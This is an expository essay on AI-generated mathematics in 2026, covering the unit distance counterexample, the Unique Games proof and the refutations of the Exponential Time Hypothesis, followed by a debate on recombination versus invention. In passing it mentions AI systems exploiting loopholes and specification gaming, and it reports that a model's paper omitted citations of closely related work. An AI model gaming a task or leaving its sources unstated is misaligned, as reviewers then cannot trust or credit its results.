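The hard part is to make *u* large without also making *v* large. In most number fields, a combination of factors need not correspond to an actual number. The combinations fall into *h* classes, and only combinations from the same class yield the numbers the proof needs. Using higher powers of the factors allows *k* + 1 choices for each pair instead of 2. This gives (*k* + 1)ᶠ combinations in all, so at least (*k* + 1)ᶠ/*h* combinations must share a class. Both *h* and *v* depend on the field's discriminant, a whole number that usually grows very fast with the degree. The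 proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of fields whose discriminants stay below *r*²ᶠ for some fixed *r*. With such a sequence, one can raise *k* until there are enough unit distances for the proof.

In Alon and colleagues' example, *r* is 510,510 and *k* is about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, which gives an exponent of 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The excess over 1 would double the number of unit distances only for a set whose size has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

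### Older results inside the proof

Most of these steps had appeared before, in work on other problems.

| Step | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Finding combinations that share a class | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, using an idea of Michel and Soundararajan |
| An endless sequence of fields with small discriminants | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Making chosen primes break up completely in all those fields | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
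| Using such sequences to build high-dimensional arrangements of points | Lenstra, Litsyn and Tsfasman, and others, for error-correcting codes and sphere packing |

The earlier methods did not exactly fit the unit distance problem. Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for example, needed only one number from a shared class, whereas the unit distance proof needs a huge supply. Mathematicians had also counted the numbers at distance 1 from zero, but in a fixed field, and Alon and colleagues identify letting the field's degree grow as a novel ingredient. Growing degrees were already familiar in sphere packing, but high-dimensional arrangements are natural there because the problem itself has many dimensions, while Erdős's problem concerns points in a plane.

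The model's own version was harder than necessary. It used many primes at once and a type of field built in steps of degree 3. After reading it, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime would do, and Victor Wang suggested steps of degree 2. The model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer, mentions possible "nuisances" with degree 2, but nobody is sure why the model avoided degree 2. The published remarks alone therefore make the model's version look tidier than it was.

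### Why people had missed it

Someone who wanted to generalise Erdős's grid would naturally pick another number field, keep it fixed, and let the set of points grow. Sawin worked out what happens. If one uses all the suitable factors of size up to *X*, there are about *X*/(2 log *X*) of them, and each doubles the number of choices. The set then has roughly *e*ˣ points, so *X* is about log *n*. The excess in the exponent is proportional to

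(number of factors)/(log *n*) ≈ 1/(2 log *X*) = 1/(2 log log *n*).

This is Erdős's bound again, and it does not depend on the degree of the field. Any differences between fields appear only in smaller terms, which sometimes help and sometimes hurt. A mathematician who tried degree 4 and then degree 6 would see no gain from either and no reason to let the degree grow without limit.

Jacob Tsimerman came close to testing this before the model did. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he tried to build a counterexample from a changing family of fields, but kept their degrees bounded. He had considered letting the degree increase, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. The construction also required many other choices, such as the sizes of the primes and the region, and a bad choice for any of them would have hidden the gain.

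Bloom lists four conditions that a mathematician would have had to meet to find the proof:

1. spend significant time on the problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had repeatedly said he believed it;
3. expect enough from other number fields to explore them at length;
4. know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory that supplies the sequence of fields, to see that existing results would finish the job.

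If the four conditions were independent and one mathematician in ten met each, one in 10,000 would meet all four. The conditions probably conflict, since people who know class field theory mostly work on other problems. Three of the nine commentators had not heard of this problem, or knew little more than its statement, before they saw the solution.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier and asked for one. Nobody can test that, and she wrote it after reading the answer, when hindsight bias is strongest. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. His own failed attempt is better evidence than any later judgment, and it suggests that knowing to look for a counterexample among number fields was not enough to find one.

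Arul Shankar, who had not met the problem before either, read the model's chain of thought. The model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, moving quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. It suggested that the enormous degrees some arrangements require may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the rest methodically. Shankar calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the solution was a generalisation of Erdős's grid. He attributes the success to patience and wide technical knowledge. He and Shankar agree on what the model did but disagree about whether such persistence counts as originality.

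### Measuring a proof by its hints

Timothy Gowers applied his proposal to judge difficulty by hints, mentioned earlier in connection with reinforcement learning, to this proof. He developed the idea with colleagues at Cambridge under the name "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gowers's version is the length of the shortest string of ones and zeros that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct a proof.

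Hints alone can't be the whole measure, because an expert could do without a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2ᵏ possible strings. Gowers therefore suggests something like

2ᵏ + *t*,

where *t* is the time an expert needs once the hints are known. To turn hints into bits, he imagines a book that assigns the shortest codes to the hints that are most often useful.

Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. This might take one bit, with 0 for "look for a counterexample" and 1 for "look for a proof". The second hint, also a general one, leads the expert back to Erdős's grid and the algebra behind it. An expert would then think of replacing the complex numbers *a* + *bi* with a larger number field. Gowers does not specialise in algebraic number theory, so he asked Sawin for the next hint. Sawin suggested trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the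 prime factors bounded in size, though he thought an expert would probably still need more help.

Gowers gives no numbers beyond the first bit. The following ones are invented, and assume that trying one string of hints takes an hour.

| Hints given | Bits (*k*) | Hours left (*t*) | 2ᵏ + *t* | The same, if the first hint is a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100,000 | 100,001 | 100,001 |
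| Look for a counterexample | 1 | 40,000 | 40,002 | 40,020 |
| Also generalise the grid | 4 | 8,000 | 8,016 | 8,160 |
| Also let the degree grow | 10 | 500 | 1,524 | 10,740 |
| Also a full outline | 20 | 10 | 1,048,586 | 10,485,770 |

The difficulty is the smallest number in the column, here 1,524. A full outline makes the expert's work easy, but nobody could guess the outline.

The last column adjusts for how surprising the first hint is. Gowers had never thought of disproving the conjecture, so he argues that being told it is false should count for more than one bit. If an expert gave the conjecture only a 5 per cent chance of being false, the hint would count for log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. That makes 2ᵏ ten times as large and raises the difficulty to 8,160. The least difficult route is then to take the first two hints and work out the third.

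Gowers acknowledges that the formula gives almost no weight to the time spent exploring a wrong hint. Tsimerman's experience suggests that following one can take a long time. If each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings took 500 hours to rule out, the total would be about half a million hours.

The full list of hints seems fairly short to Gowers. He guesses that the 2010s proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz about how many different distances there must be between *n* points would need a much longer one, because it used several tools with no obvious connection to the problem. He calls this wild speculation, but the comparison explains his reaction to the news. He misheard the result in a video call as a proof of the conjecture and spent the evening thinking that AI might soon overtake mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next day that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a machine reaching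 a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He also wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, and bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

A later experiment gives some independent evidence that the hints were within reach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro work on a problem together and carry partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. Without internet access, the system reached the same central plan as OpenAI's model in 15 rounds and set it out in a 22-page draft. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's model found the plan by luck. But the people who ran the system already knew that a counterexample existed, and an instruction to look for one would have given away Gowers's first hint.

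### What people built on the idea

OpenAI's model had proved that the exponent exceeds 1 without calculating by how much. Within days, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) sharpened every step of the proof and reached 1.014. Ignoring a constant factor, that exponent gives twice as many unit distances as an exponent of 1 for a set of about 2 × 10²¹ points. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is one of a series of later attempts to tune such constructions.

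The idea also helped to settle a different question. For a set *A* of numbers, let *A* + *A* be all the sums of two members and *AA* all the products. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 products. The first ten powers of 2, starting at 1, have 19 products but 55 sums. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi are usually credited with the conjecture that no large set can keep both small, so that one of the two must contain nearly |*A*|² numbers, where |*A*| is the size of the set. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026), the researchers construct arbitrarily large sets of real numbers with

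|*A* + *A*| and |*AA*| both at most |*A*|^(2 − *c*),

for a fixed *c* above zero. A rough calculation allows *c* = 0.00000087.

They started from an older example that multiplies every power of 2 in some range by every number in an interval. The interval limits the number of distinct sums, and the powers of 2 limit the number of distinct products. The example narrowly fails to disprove the conjecture because powers of 2 thin out too quickly. In a number field of high degree, one can replace them with units, which are far more plentiful. Units are whole-number-like members of the field whose reciprocals are also whole-number-like, such as 1 + √2. The conjecture may still hold for ordinary whole numbers.

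The four researchers say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try fields of large degree, but that the main ideas in the proof were almost entirely human. GPT-5.5 Pro served as a sounding board and contributed one lemma. It concerns a unit *u* in a field with only real positions, and states that if every position lies between 1/1.618 and 1.618 in absolute value, then *u* is 1 or −1. To prove it, take

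*a* = *u*² + 1/*u*² − 2 = (*u* − 1/*u*)².

Every position of *a* is then at least 0 and less than 1. Their product must be a whole number, so it is 0, which makes *a* itself 0 and *u* equal to 1 or −1. The lemma is neat and replaced a more complicated theorem by Andrzej Schinzel, but a good student could have found it.

*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) also began from the idea of high-degree fields. But the idea did not work when Sawin tried to adapt it to the problem that Guth and Katz had nearly solved. A prime factor of size *q* doubles the number of choices in the unit distance problem, but it improves the count in Guth and Katz's problem only by a factor of 1 + 1/*q*, so the gains from many primes add up far too slowly to make up for the larger discriminants those primes require.

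### An unfamiliar code for the Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. One was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture.

A unique game is a puzzle with many unknowns, each of which takes one of a fixed list of values, say 0 to 6. Each rule links two unknowns so that choosing a value for one leaves only one possible value for the other. For example, a rule might require that *x* − *y* leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. If a solution satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find by guessing one unknown and following the rules from there. The conjecture is about puzzles that have no such solution. It states that, if the list of values is long enough, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle where 99 per cent of the rules can hold together from one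 where at most 1 per cent can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for a vast range of other problems. The conjecture implies that, for many practical optimisation problems, the standard approximation methods are the best possible fast ones.

In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof of the conjecture by 2011, in 2016 he expected one by 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. Many complexity theorists doubted that the conjecture was true.

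Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. Aaronson published the messages she sent him on the night of the release, in which she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Proofs in this field replace each value in a puzzle with a long, redundant description, or code, so that a checker can catch most errors by reading only a few entries. The standard one is the long code, which records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. With seven possible values, there are 2⁷, or 128, such questions. A noise test compares the answers to two questions that differ only slightly, and rarely finds a disagreement if the description is correct. Moshkovitz did not recognise the new code as the long code or as a shorter version called the short code. She called it "some alien craziness"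 and described it as a recursive construction.

None of the nine commentators had said anything like this about the unit distance proof, whose parts they could name. Moshkovitz has spent her career on the subject, so her failure to recognise the code is good evidence that it was new to the field's specialists, though it is also a first impression. According to Aaronson, hardly anyone had yet understood any of the released proofs. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she needed another AI system to extract its main claims, and she thought its citations were often irrelevant. An unfamiliar presentation can make a known object hard to recognise, as happened when researchers examined the multiplication networks with a tool suited to addition.

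Moshkovitz also suspects that there may be a proof using a more natural code, based on half-spaces. If so, the strange code was one of several possible routes. Human researchers had also been making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to receive messages on 11 September about a rumoured AI proof, advising him to publish anything he had. Three computer scientists then quickly released a milestone result of their own, which fell short of the full conjecture. A detailed comparison of the two approaches would show more about the code's novelty than first reactions do.

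### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that the switch puzzles described at the start require exponential time. OpenAI's preprint is dated 17 October and was revised on 25 October. Anthropic's is dated 26 October, the day OpenAI announced its result. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites Claude as the author of Anthropic's preprint.

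In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives a more precise running time for OpenAI's algorithm than Aaronson's rough exp(*n*/√log *n*), with an extra factor of log log *n* in the exponent. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and it still works if each rule involves four switches, or any other fixed number, instead of three. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the same running time for Anthropic's algorithm, so both may rest on the same idea. If two companies' models found it within days of each other, after nobody had in 27 years, any sufficiently strong model could probably have found it by then.

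Specialists understood this proof much faster than the one for unique games. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted simpler but slower versions. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions, but that the main ideas behind their constructions were their own.

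Short proofs of famous statements are unusual. In his remarks on unit distances, Daniel Litt could name only a few well-known problems that had been solved by a short, clever argument, and he predicted that AI would soon produce more examples. He suggests that people may miss such proofs because they have settled on a wrong belief about the answer, or because the proof needs ideas from a field they don't know. The first reason plainly applies here, since anyone who had built on the hypothesis had little reason to look for an algorithm that would refute it. OpenAI has arranged for Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, to study the proof with Ryan Williams.

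The new algorithm has no practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type would beat existing ones on general puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, a number with more than 1,800 digits. The algorithm also does not speed up every hard problem. For example, translating the travelling salesman problem into a switch puzzle adds so many switches that the gain disappears.

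Much of what researchers had derived from the hypothesis survives in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues show that hundreds of earlier results hold, with a tiny loss in the exponent, under a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. That conjecture rules out only running times such as 2^(*n*^0.99), where the power of *n* is below 1 by a fixed amount. The new algorithm is slower than that for large *n*, because *n*/√log *n* eventually exceeds *n*^0.99. The discovery was surprising because it showed that the hypothesis was false, although it did not make the puzzles much easier to solve.

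### Answers that specialists had not expected

If a proof contradicts what specialists believe, the AI system can't have taken its conclusion from the prevailing opinion in its training data. The proof may still use familiar methods, as the unit distance proof did. Some of the 2026 results contradicted what specialists believed, and others agreed with it.

| Question | What specialists had believed | Answer |
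|---|---|---|
| Does the exponent for unit distances approach 1? | Yes, by common belief | No |
| Do switch puzzles require exponential time? | Hundreds of results assumed so | No |
| Can a quantum computer with the right lookup table carry out any operation quickly? | Most expected not | Yes |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Opinion was divided | Yes |
| Can computers with very little memory do without random choices? | Never in serious doubt | Yes |

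The third question is the unitary synthesis problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. OpenAI's paper proves that for every operation on *n* quantum bits, there is a table of yes-or-no answers that lets a quantum computer perform the operation in a number of steps that grows only as a power of *n*. The paper gives no efficient way to construct the table. Aaronson's account of what most people expected is from memory, but he posted it the day after the release and said in it that he and his colleagues had been wrong.

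Several of the improvements were tiny. The unit distance exponent first exceeded 1 by about 10⁻³⁸, and the new algorithm for switch puzzles needs absurdly large inputs. Another October result speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. The transform had taken time proportional to *n* log *n* since the 1960s, and Aaronson puts the new time at *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". Effects this small never appear in examples that people can draw or compute, so decades of examples would have kept supporting the wrong answer. Bloom makes a related point, that Erdős probably grew more confident as the years passed and nobody improved on his grid.

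### Missing citations and unseen failures

Specialists can recognise only the sources they know, and they cannot search OpenAI's unpublished training data for an earlier version of the unit distance argument or of the code in the Unique Games proof. Alon and colleagues attribute the crucial ideas to earlier papers "at least in retrospect", which leaves open whether the model drew on those papers. Wang thinks the chain of thought probably shows that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

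The model's paper did not properly cite that closely related work. Wood points out that if a person had left out such citations, readers would assume he had not known the papers and had found the ideas himself. They can't assume this of a model that has, in some sense, read everything, so they can't tell from the omission whether the model rediscovered the ideas or remembered them.

Outsiders also see few of the failures. Wood stresses that the unit distance result leaves out all the times AI produced a wrong proof with equal confidence. According to Litt, the best mathematics AI had done on its own by May came from running models through whole lists of problems and keeping the ones they solved. If a company works this way, its published results will contain a larger share of what suits its models, such as counterexamples and short arguments, than a random sample of open problems would. Even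 with 372 results released at once, outsiders can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems OpenAI's models attempted.

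## Whether recombination can be told apart from invention

Mathematicians found an earlier source for nearly every step of the unit distance proof, but some of them called the proof ingenious. People have long argued about whether a solution made of known parts can count as invention. In debates about AI, they often conflate three claims: that models copy, that they only combine known parts, and that they cannot change the framework in which people pose a problem.

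Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity help separate these claims. Combinational creativity means combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means finding something new within an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting, without changing its rules. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares it to turning off a motorway onto a small road that was already on the map but that the driver had never noticed. Transformational creativity means changing the rules themselves. For example, the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé had to give up the assumption that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

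| Claim | Creativity it allows models | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Models only copy | None | A useful result that the training data does not contain, even in other words |
| Models only combine known parts | Combinational | A useful result with an essential part that has no source in the training data |
| Models cannot change the framework | Combinational and exploratory | A useful result that breaks a rule everyone working on the problem had taken for granted |

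The first claim is false in general. The network that learned addition modulo 113 was trained on fewer than a third of the sums and got nearly all the others right. But models sometimes copy long passages, so it is still worth checking whether a particular output is a copy.

The second claim fails for systems that learn by self-play from random weights, because they have no human ideas to combine. It is much harder to test for language models, because nobody outside the companies that build the strongest ones can search their training data.

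### The case that models only recombine

The best-known version of the recombination view comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It described a language model as a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how likely they are to occur together and "without any reference to meaning". Bender still defends the description in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, where she quotes it again and adds a newer name, "synthetic text extruding machine". She also denies ever saying that "AI is a stochastic parrot". The phrase referred to language models used to produce text, so AlphaZero is not a counterexample.

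Most of this description concerns meaning, and evidence of novelty can't show whether a model understands what it writes. But "haphazardly" is hard to reconcile with the proofs of 2026, because Lean rejects a proof if any step is wrong, and a haphazard arrangement of familiar steps would almost never pass.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, proposed a more testable version. In 2023 he compared a language model to a database of small programs absorbed from text. A prompt retrieves one program or a blend of several, and the model fails when nothing stored fits the task. He revised his assessment in December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on his puzzles, and wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. Adapting to a new puzzle falls well short of inventing a new idea, but it is more than we would expect from his database comparison.

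Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) defend the third claim in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. They accept that agents produce valuable, new and surprising results, but argue that these come from interpolation or extrapolation. Suppose all the examples lie on a line, at 1, 2 and 4. Placing a new point at 3 is interpolation, and placing one at 7 is extrapolation. They call leaving the line hyperpolation, and they think transformational creativity requires it. One of their cases is a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 proposed after simplifying a series of expressions and finding a pattern in them. They classify this as extrapolation.

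They argue that an agent stays within what people have already thought because it picks each action by predicting what is likely to come next, according to a model of human language. Even when an agent writes its own tools, the same language model writes them. But they make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns, and developers now routinely train their strongest models with reinforcement learning, which can have that effect. Low probability also doesn't rule out a solution in principle, since training with partial credit can reach very improbable solutions in stages.

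Franceschelli and Musolesi say what would change their minds, such as an agent that invented a new programming paradigm or non-Euclidean geometry. They doubt that anyone can test for this systematically. One existing test is to train a system on examples in *n* dimensions and ask it about *n* + 1, but the person who writes the test must already have thought of the extra dimension.

### Human inventions are largely combinations too

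The usual reply is that people also invent by combining what they know. Two large studies, one of scientific papers and one of patents, support this.

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers. They looked at which journals each paper cited together, and compared how often each pair of journals occurred with how often it would occur by chance. To find the chance level, they repeatedly shuffled the citations among all the papers while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. Each pair then got the score

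*z* = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / (standard deviation after shuffling).

A positive score means scientists cite the two journals together more often than expected by chance. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a conventional pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, an unusual one.

Each paper has many such pairs. Uzzi's group called a paper highly conventional if its median score was in the top half of all papers, and said it contained unusual pairings if its 10th-percentile score was below zero. They then counted how many papers of each type were "hits", meaning among the 5 per cent most cited within eight years.

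| Papers from 1990 to 2000 | With unusual pairings | Without unusual pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11 hits per 100 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers drew mainly on very familiar combinations and added a few rare ones. The unit distance proof looks broadly similar, since it applies established number theory to a problem in plane geometry.

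In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied United States patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label the technologies responsible for each invention's novelty, choosing from about 161,000 codes. Seventy-seven per cent of the patents have at least two codes, and the share with only one has fallen from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent. Roughly 60 per cent of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and the other 40 per cent reused an existing one. These proportions held for almost two centuries, although the supply of new codes slowed sharply after about 1870 and inventors have since worked mostly with existing technologies.

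Most patented inventions are made entirely of known parts, so an AI system's solution can still be an invention even if all its parts are familiar.

The patent evidence does not show that every new combination is inventive. The patent codes allow about 13 billion pairs, before counting larger combinations, and inventors have used only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Youn and colleagues give espresso-making toothbrushes as an example of a combination nobody needs. Boden similarly says that ideas have to be joined by some intelligible link, not thrown together like marbles shaken in a bag. GPT-5's phrase about a whisper that embarrassed the chairs was also a new combination, but that does not by itself make it inventive.

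Both studies are also poor at detecting changes of framework. A paper proposing that benzene is a ring would appear in the data only as the pairs of journals it cited. Patents cover specific devices and methods, and the Wright brothers' patent of 1906 was for a way of controlling a flying machine, not for the idea of an aeroplane. So neither study can show whether the most important human inventions consist of anything besides combination. Citations are also an imperfect guide to a paper's value, and Youn and colleagues state that their results give no information about the quality of the patents.

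### Judging the process or the product

Some critics accept that a solution is new and useful but deny that the system was creative, because of how it found the solution. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, judged AlphaGo's process by two abilities that psychologists look for in animals. One is trying out actions in the mind before performing them, which may be how some ravens pull up food on a string at the first attempt. The other is a general understanding of how things work, which lets an animal put an object to a new use.

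Halina argues that AlphaGo has a version of the first ability, because its search plays out possible games before it moves. It lacks the second. In Tibetan Go, for example, a player earns extra points for occupying all four corners of the board. People adapt to this rule easily, but AlphaGo can't play the game successfully.

A crow called Betty shows why psychologists care how an animal solves a problem. In 2002 she bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. This looked like insight until researchers learned that crows of her species naturally make hooked tools. The hook worked equally well under either explanation, but a bird that understands hooks is more likely to solve other unfamiliar problems than one following an inherited routine.

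Although Halina finds AlphaGo's process limited, she thinks there is a compelling case that its play was transformational. Go players learn proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", and AlphaGo repeatedly played along the second line and won. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) instead gives move 37 as an example of exploratory creativity. The two readings differ on which rules define the conceptual space. AlphaGo followed the rules of Go but broke rules of strategy that professionals had taken for granted. Boden defines a conceptual space loosely, as any disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values, so her definition allows both readings.

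The philosopher Heather Champion prefers to judge outcomes. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, she responds to the philosophers Ratti and Boge, who argue that machine learning is unlikely to change scientific concepts because people build their existing concepts into it. For instance, a network trained to classify cells learns from labels that biologists have already chosen.

Champion replies that a label can identify something without explaining it. In 2018 researchers trained a network to predict where the aftershocks of an earthquake would occur. They labelled each location by whether an aftershock had happened there, without assuming anything about the cause. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.849, compared with 0.583 for existing theory. The researchers then found that three physical quantities accounted for nearly all of the pattern in its predictions,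 which pointed towards a better theory even though the labels used old concepts.

This is a good answer to the argument about labels, but people did the theoretical work in this case. Champion accepts that because she is interested in what people and machines discover together. Someone who wants to know what the network contributed must still separate its work from theirs.

A solution is unanticipated if people didn't expect it, whether the system reached it by recombination or invention. The distinction matters more for predicting what the system will do next. For example, a Go program that can't cope with an extra rule about corners is unlikely to find unanticipated solutions outside ordinary Go.

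### Tracing the parts afterwards

Once a solution is known, it can nearly always be divided into familiar parts. Even Boden's standard example of transformation can be described as recombination: chemists knew about chains of carbon atoms, everyone knew what a ring was, and Kekulé combined the two. Whether a solution counts as recombination also depends on the size of the parts. If only whole solutions count as parts, almost everything is invention, but with small enough parts everything is recombination, since even a novel consists of words in the dictionary.

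The patent record has this problem because examiners who create a code for a new technology also add it to earlier patents that used the technology. Suppose a 2005 patent leads them to create a code, which they then add to a 1987 patent as well. The 2005 invention had seemed to contain a new part, but the corrected record shows that the part was old. The correction may be right, but nobody had recognised the 1987 patent as a source until they knew from the 2005 patent what to look for.

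A result can also be unexpected even when its parts are old. Champion describes a computer search for experiments that produce entangled photons, particles of light whose states are linked. The search could use only two special crystals. Researchers thought each crystal produced three-dimensional entanglement, so they expected a maximum of 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found a design that reached ten. The researchers later discovered that the design relied on a technique published in 1991, which nobody had used for this purpose.

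The ten results from an early version of OpenAI's Astra model, published in August 2026, raised the same difficulty. One concerns pairs of players who play many copies of a quantum game at once. Henry Yuen had proved in 2016 that their chance of winning every copy falls at least as fast as some power of the number of copies, and OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Yuen as saying that the proof starts where his own paper stopped and uses tricks that are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other fields. Yuen did not yet understand why anyone would have tried this approach. A month earlier he had given the problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress, although his paper had been public for years.

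Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reports that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in the ten proofs. The missing citations are a fair complaint and evidence that the model drew on existing work, but not that it copied whole proofs, since the problems were still open.

A list of parts leaves out the difficulty of choosing them. Suppose an invention combines three of the 161,000 patent codes. There are about 700 trillion possible sets of three, so it takes

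log₂(161,000³ / 6) ≈ 49 bits

to say which three, even if each is in every textbook. Inventors don't choose at random, and a good reason for trying two of the codes together would remove many of those bits. Gowers's hint measure gives credit for such choices in proofs, which a simple division into old and new parts can't do.

The other remedy is to set the standard before seeing the solution. Investigators would have to write down which sources count as known, how large a part may be, and how long specialists will search for matches. They should also apply the same test to human solutions to similar problems, since we would learn nothing about machines from a standard that no human solution could meet. Using language models trained only on text from before a certain year makes part of this easier, because the cutoff limits the list of sources.

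*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) suggests how to do something similar for changes of framework. It separates the requirements of a task, *H*, which must stay the same, from the working assumptions, *R*, which a solver may change. An ordinary search looks for a solution *s* under the existing assumptions. A transformational search has two stages:

propose new assumptions *R*′, given *H* and *R*; then find *s*, given *H* and *R*′.

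For benzene, *H* would include its chemical formula and the reactions chemists had observed, and *R* would include the assumption that carbon atoms form open strings. A ring structure drops that assumption, so it changes *R* but still satisfies *H*. Altering the formula would change *H*, which is closer to specification gaming than to transformation.

This scheme is weak because somebody has to write down *R*, and the most important assumptions may be ones that nobody notices they are making. Boden also admits there is no sharp line between exploring a space and transforming it, because even a trivial change to a rule permits something that was impossible before. People would still have to judge whether a change was deep enough to count.

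### Whether a model has changed a framework

Boden describes an experiment that refuted some theorists' claim that no artificial system could acquire a fundamentally new capacity. Their favourite example was a new sense organ. They said a program might improve a light sensor but could not produce the first one, because its designers decide in advance which kinds of signal it can receive. In the experiment, researchers at the University of Sussex were evolving real electronic circuits to act as oscillators, which generate a regular signal. One circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended partly on the order in which someone had set the switches, and on a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in.

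The theorists' published argument makes this unusually good evidence that the result was unanticipated. But the system evolved rather than learning by gradient training, and people, not the system, recognised the circuit as a radio. The system also exploited a chance feature of its surroundings, much as other systems exploit loopholes. Boden doubts that researchers could produce such a transformation on purpose.

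In mathematics, the most direct testimony against a change of framework comes from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. After the company published its ten results in August 2026, he wrote that "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures" (quoted in Alberto 2026). He added that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success. An employee has little reason to understate his company's achievement, so the remark is credible. But it describes what one model had done by August, which is weaker evidence about what models can do. By OpenAI's estimate, finding all ten solutions took only about $2,000 worth of computing at its public prices. The model's task was also to settle existing questions, so it had little occasion to pose new ones.

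In the same month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argued that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. The October proofs have made that judgment out of date, at least for solving problems. They are less decisive about whether models can invent new frameworks. The best candidate for a new framework is the unfamiliar code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which a leading specialist could not connect with the codes she knew. If mathematicians begin to study such codes for their own sake, the proof may have opened a new line of research. So far, though, the code has served to answer a question that a person had asked. The matrix multiplication and switch-puzzle results likewise overturned beliefs about the answers to existing questions.

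Critics raised the same objection to the 1980s programs that rediscovered laws of physics. Those programs found the right equations, but people had programmed them to look for mathematical relationships in the data. Boden accepts that Galileo's greater achievement was to ask whether such relationships existed. She also points out that nearly all professional science is exploration, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their careers exploring. A model that only answers other people's questions may still be doing what most scientists do.

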